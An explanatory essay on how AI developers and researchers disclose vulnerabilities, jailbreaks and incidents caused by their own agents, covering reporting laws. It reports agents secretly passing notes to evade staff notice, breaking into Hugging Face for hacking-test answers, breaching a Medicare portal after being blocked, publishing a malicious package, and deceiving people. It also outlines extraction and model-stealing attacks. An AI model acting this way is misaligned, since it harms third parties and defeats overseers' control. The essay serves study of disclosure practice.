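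The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of recipients. If each organisation had a hypothetical 0.1 per cent chance of leaking on any given day, a secret shared among 20 organisations for a week would have a 13 per cent chance of getting out. With 200 organisations, the chance would be 75 per cent. OpenAI's plan partly allows for this by delaying the widest notification until the fix is nearly ready. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties, because it has seen such arrangements cause leaks and delay patches. That protects the secret better but leaves hosting companies no time to prepare.

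### Flaws in the models themselves

The new deadlines mostly apply to vulnerabilities that AI companies find in other people's software. Anthropic's policy gives a volunteer 30 days to fix a serious vulnerability, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to fixing a jailbreak of Claude in that time, because it generally excludes reports that outsiders send to the company. A separate policy covers those reports.

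A single deadline would be hard to set for language models because repair time depends so much on the type of repair. A developer can change a filter or disconnect a tool within hours. Anthropic needed about two weeks to train a new classifier against the Fable jailbreak. Retraining the model usually takes longer, since the developer also has to check that the new version hasn't become worse at something else. Prompt injection might never be completely fixed, so an embargo that lasts until the fix is complete could go on indefinitely.

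With a hosted model, attackers get no patch to study and users have nothing to install, so a researcher could publish the details within days of a fix that works, unless other developers' models have the same flaw.

AI researchers have often borrowed the 90-day deadline from ordinary software. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that an odd kind of prompt could make ChatGPT stop conversing and output text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, exactly 90 days later. That was more than enough time for OpenAI to add a filter for such prompts, but the memorised text would still be in the model. Training a replacement that memorised less would probably have taken longer.

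Carlini and colleagues (2024) also waited 90 days before publishing their method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. They recovered the final layer of two smaller OpenAI models by analysing the numerical scores that the company's servers returned with the models' answers. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. Neither company had to retrain a model, so a shorter wait might have been enough. The researchers had also worked out the size of one part of GPT-3.5, but at OpenAI's request they left the number out of the paper, with no date set for publishing it.

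Someone else may find a flaw even if it is kept secret indefinitely. Under the same model of rediscovery, someone else has an even chance of finding it within 35 days at the higher rate, or within about 11 months at the lower one. The rate for jailbreaks could be higher still, because anyone with an account can look for them and many people do so for fun.

Project Zero's decision to disclose vulnerabilities on a set date, whether or not they have been fixed, would be useful here. A developer may say that a new filter has solved the problem while the researcher can still get past it by rewording the prompt. With a set date, they don't have to agree on whether the problem is solved. But if the researcher publishes the working prompt on that date, other people can also reword it to get past the filter.

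Different details could therefore come out at different times. In a trial that began in 2025, Project Zero announced vulnerabilities within a week of reporting them, giving the deadline but no technical details. A researcher who finds a prompt injection could do the same, then publish the attack route and the remedy after 30 days. The exact wording could wait until independent testers had tried a few hundred variations against the repaired product.

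## What should developers disclose about incidents caused by their own models?

Within days of discovering an incident, developers should tell the people their model harmed. They should then tell the public which model was involved, what it did and when staff first saw signs of trouble. OpenAI and Anthropic both had to decide what to disclose in 2026, after their agents broke into other organisations' computers during internal testing.

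In an incident, the harm or intrusion has already happened, whereas an outsider usually reports a flaw that somebody might exploit later. The developer also holds nearly all the evidence of an incident, including the instructions, the logs and the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that existing reporting relies mostly on public data, which leaves out the chain of thought and an agent's browsing history.

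When a developer's agent breaks into another organisation's systems, the developer should tell that organisation, which may not know about the break-in and needs to change passwords and find out what the agent read. Keeping the break-in secret from the victim protects only the developer, unlike an embargo on a flaw, which can protect users.

The model's behaviour is also part of the flaw, because an agent may look for another way into a server after the owner fixes the vulnerability it used.

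### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI identified the attackers. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords it had found in an internal investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI realised that the attackers were its own agents. It told the public on 21 July.

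On 5 August, Michael Dalton and Eric Wallace of OpenAI gave a 40-minute talk at Black Hat about the attack. The talk was a late addition to the programme, and *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months leading up to Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described it as the first time OpenAI executives had spoken out about the hack.

The main news on stage was that the agents had broken into OpenAI's own systems first. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), agents had been leaving one another notes since May in Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI used to store software packages. They shared what they had learned, including new vulnerabilities, and eventually took control of the program. After they overloaded it on 4 July, OpenAI deleted the notes, repaired the program and resumed its tests. Within days the agents were exchanging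 notes another way, and they later broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to a hacking test.

OpenAI had reported the first vulnerability to JFrog on 6 July, so coordinated disclosure worked for the software. But JFrog's patch could not change the agents' behavior, which OpenAI had not yet warned the public about.

Dalton called the incident a "watershed moment" and predicted that criminals would soon use groups of agents in the same way. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that Dalton urged companies to experiment with AI for defence and to limit what each system can reach. OpenAI sells models that companies could use for defence, but Dalton also recommended open-weight models.

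IANS Research's *Black Hat* (2026) called the talk one of the most anticipated of the week, and Willison recommended the video for its detail about what happened inside OpenAI. According to Transmit Security, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded from the incident that AI safety would be solved in the open, with broad access for every defender. That conclusion favors his company, which hosts open models. Hugging Face also investigated the incident itself. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that the company recovered about 17,600 agent actions and found that the agents had reached five customer datasets. Outsiders could therefore compare OpenAI's account with a second one, which is rare in such cases.

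Three weeks after the talk, OpenAI published a technical report that was less flattering to the company. In Cybersecurity Dive's account of the talk, the agents had exchanged messages without employees' knowledge. According to the report, a monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to a test in which agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop. Another team had seen similar activity, including forbidden internet access, in late May. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

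The technical report also reveals that agents had used Hugging Face customers' leaked passwords in May, once to create a repository on the site. OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

The missed warnings are probably the most useful part for other developers, who can ask whether their own staff would have stopped the test. But a company also has the most reason to leave them out. OpenAI brought in researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, who published their own report. However, Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had set the terms of their review, which limited them to roughly the week of the breach and a few days in its offices. The review could therefore reveal little about the warnings in May and June.

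In another episode, outside researchers revealed on 4 September that they had found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. They thought OpenAI's employees had probably learned of the activity and shut the agents down. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

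### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked its request for some information. The agent broke in and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

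The government was angrier about the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from e-mails and text messages released to parliament. The break-in happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, after searching billions of test and training runs. The company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September.

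The e-mail went to an address where the public reports vulnerabilities. Nobody at the agency looked at it for almost 36 hours, and staff took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the e-mail arrived. When Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, he complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

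OpenAI had used the channel for outside researchers and called the incident a "security vulnerability". It explained in the e-mail that a model had read files and created a test file on the server. But staff who sort vulnerability reports expect to read about something that could happen, and this had already happened 12 weeks earlier. A call to the agency's head of security would have made that harder to miss.

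OpenAI may have needed part of the 29 days to work out what the agent had touched. It could still have sent a short warning in August and the details later. The government was slow too, and its own systems had failed to detect the break-in. Albanese said the investigation would examine why.

### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic started searching its own records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. By the next day it had found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. This is unusually direct evidence that publishing an incident can help defenders, because OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that found them.

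All three incidents happened during hacking exercises built by an outside company. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. In one case, a model copied several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems.

In its July account, Anthropic blamed the set-up more than the models. It argued that the models had believed they were in a simulation, and it was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

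In an assessment published on 9 September, Anthropic withdrew much of this. Its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents and changed the evidence they saw. Clearer signs that the target was real made little difference to Claude Mythos 5's behavior until the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model kept attacking in most of its reruns, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Anthropic also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

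The company had also missed an incident from January. It widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found no others as serious. It published the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the case that worried it most, so outsiders can check its interpretation. METR also agreed to investigate, initially for eight weeks. It has access to material from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. These terms are much broader than those Fortune described at OpenAI.

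Despite its later correction, Anthropic had good reason to publish in July rather than wait until September. The information about the dates, victims and damage was reliable enough in July, and the victims needed it. The explanation of why the models acted as they did was not yet reliable, and the company could have left that question open.

The table compares the main dates.

| Incident | Agent acted | Developer knew | Victim told | Public told |
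|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the government |
| Anthropic's first three | From April | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |

Anthropic took about as long as OpenAI, or longer, to notice some of its incidents, but it told the first victims three days after finding out. Developers need better monitoring to notice incidents sooner, but they can tell victims sooner mostly by deciding to.

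The organisation running an agent isn't always its developer. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had deceived real people during one of its tests. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* notes that the institute told GitHub before it published, and that GitHub suspended the agent's account and worked with the institute to warn affected users. The institute ran the test and had the logs, so it was better placed than Anthropic to give the first warning.

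### What 59 disclosures left out

Manifold Security, which sells AI security, has collected 59 publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators had not intended. The incidents took place between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports a median of 70 days from the agent's first action to disclosure. Only 24 per cent of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12 per cent, or about seven, gave the exact model and version.

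Manifold benefits if companies worry about agents. It can count only public incidents, which leaves out those that developers never noticed or never disclosed, so the usual delay may be longer than 70 days. The median also combines the time developers took to notice an incident with the time they took to disclose it. A company that found an incident after 68 days and disclosed it two days later counts the same as one that hid an incident for 70 days.

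Developers should take similar care when reporting root causes, because they don't always know why a model misbehaved. Anthropic examined its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and could not find a single cause. It is more useful for a developer to admit this than to offer a tidy explanation too early.

Developers have less excuse for leaving out the model and version, because companies that use the same model want to know whether their own agents might behave the same way. OpenAI blamed the Hugging Face attack mainly on an internal model with no public name, and customers learn little from that. But it also disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, had taken part with fewer safeguards than customers get.

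Jack Nelson, the security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to IT Brew that CVE records could be a rough guide to what companies should disclose. The product and version details in a CVE record would alone improve on most of Manifold's sample. But a reader also needs to know what the developer asked the agent to do, which safeguards were off, what the agent could reach and whether anyone ignored a warning. The developer can leave out the victim's name and any method that still works.

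Lawyers may advise developers to disclose less, because a frank account could become evidence against the company that wrote it. Mondaq's article notes that US laws against unauthorised access may be relevant to the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents.

### What the law requires

Current laws mainly require companies to report incidents to a government agency, and most of the incidents described here probably fall outside those laws or are only arguably covered.

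| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties since 11 September 2026 | Makers of software and connected devices, to a national response team and the EU agency ENISA | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice, a final report later | The maker must inform affected users |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | No general duty to publish |
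| California's SB 53, since 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly reports from the office |

The Cyber Resilience Act requires a product's maker to report vulnerabilities that a malicious actor has exploited and severe incidents that affect the product's security. If the Hugging Face attack had happened after 11 September, JFrog might have had to report the vulnerabilities in Artifactory, though it isn't clear that an agent looking for test answers is a "malicious actor". The Act would not have required OpenAI to explain its agents' behaviour.

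The AI Act comes closer, defining a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to property or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models adds reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Act sets separate deadlines for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. But the Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

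California's law covers loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the agents' hidden notes qualify, but the Medicare breach almost certainly wouldn't. If it had, a 15-day reporting limit counted from 12 August would have run out on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI's e-mail. The report would have gone to an office in California, and the law would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

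The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* identifies a further weakness in the AI Act: its reporting duties begin when a company knows about an incident. Developers that search their logs thoroughly therefore take on legal duties and bad publicity that others avoid by never searching. Lawmakers could reduce the advantage of not searching by also requiring developers to log their agents' actions and check the logs regularly.

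The Next Web also reports that OpenAI asked the US Congress to require prompt written notice whenever a model gets around security controls. That rule would depend on what the model did, so it could cover the Medicare breach even though nobody was hurt. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting for AI companies whose models hack others by mistake, and plans AI safety legislation for 2027. Either rule would need to specify who receives the notice, because OpenAI's written notice to Services Australia went to an inbox that staff checked once a day.
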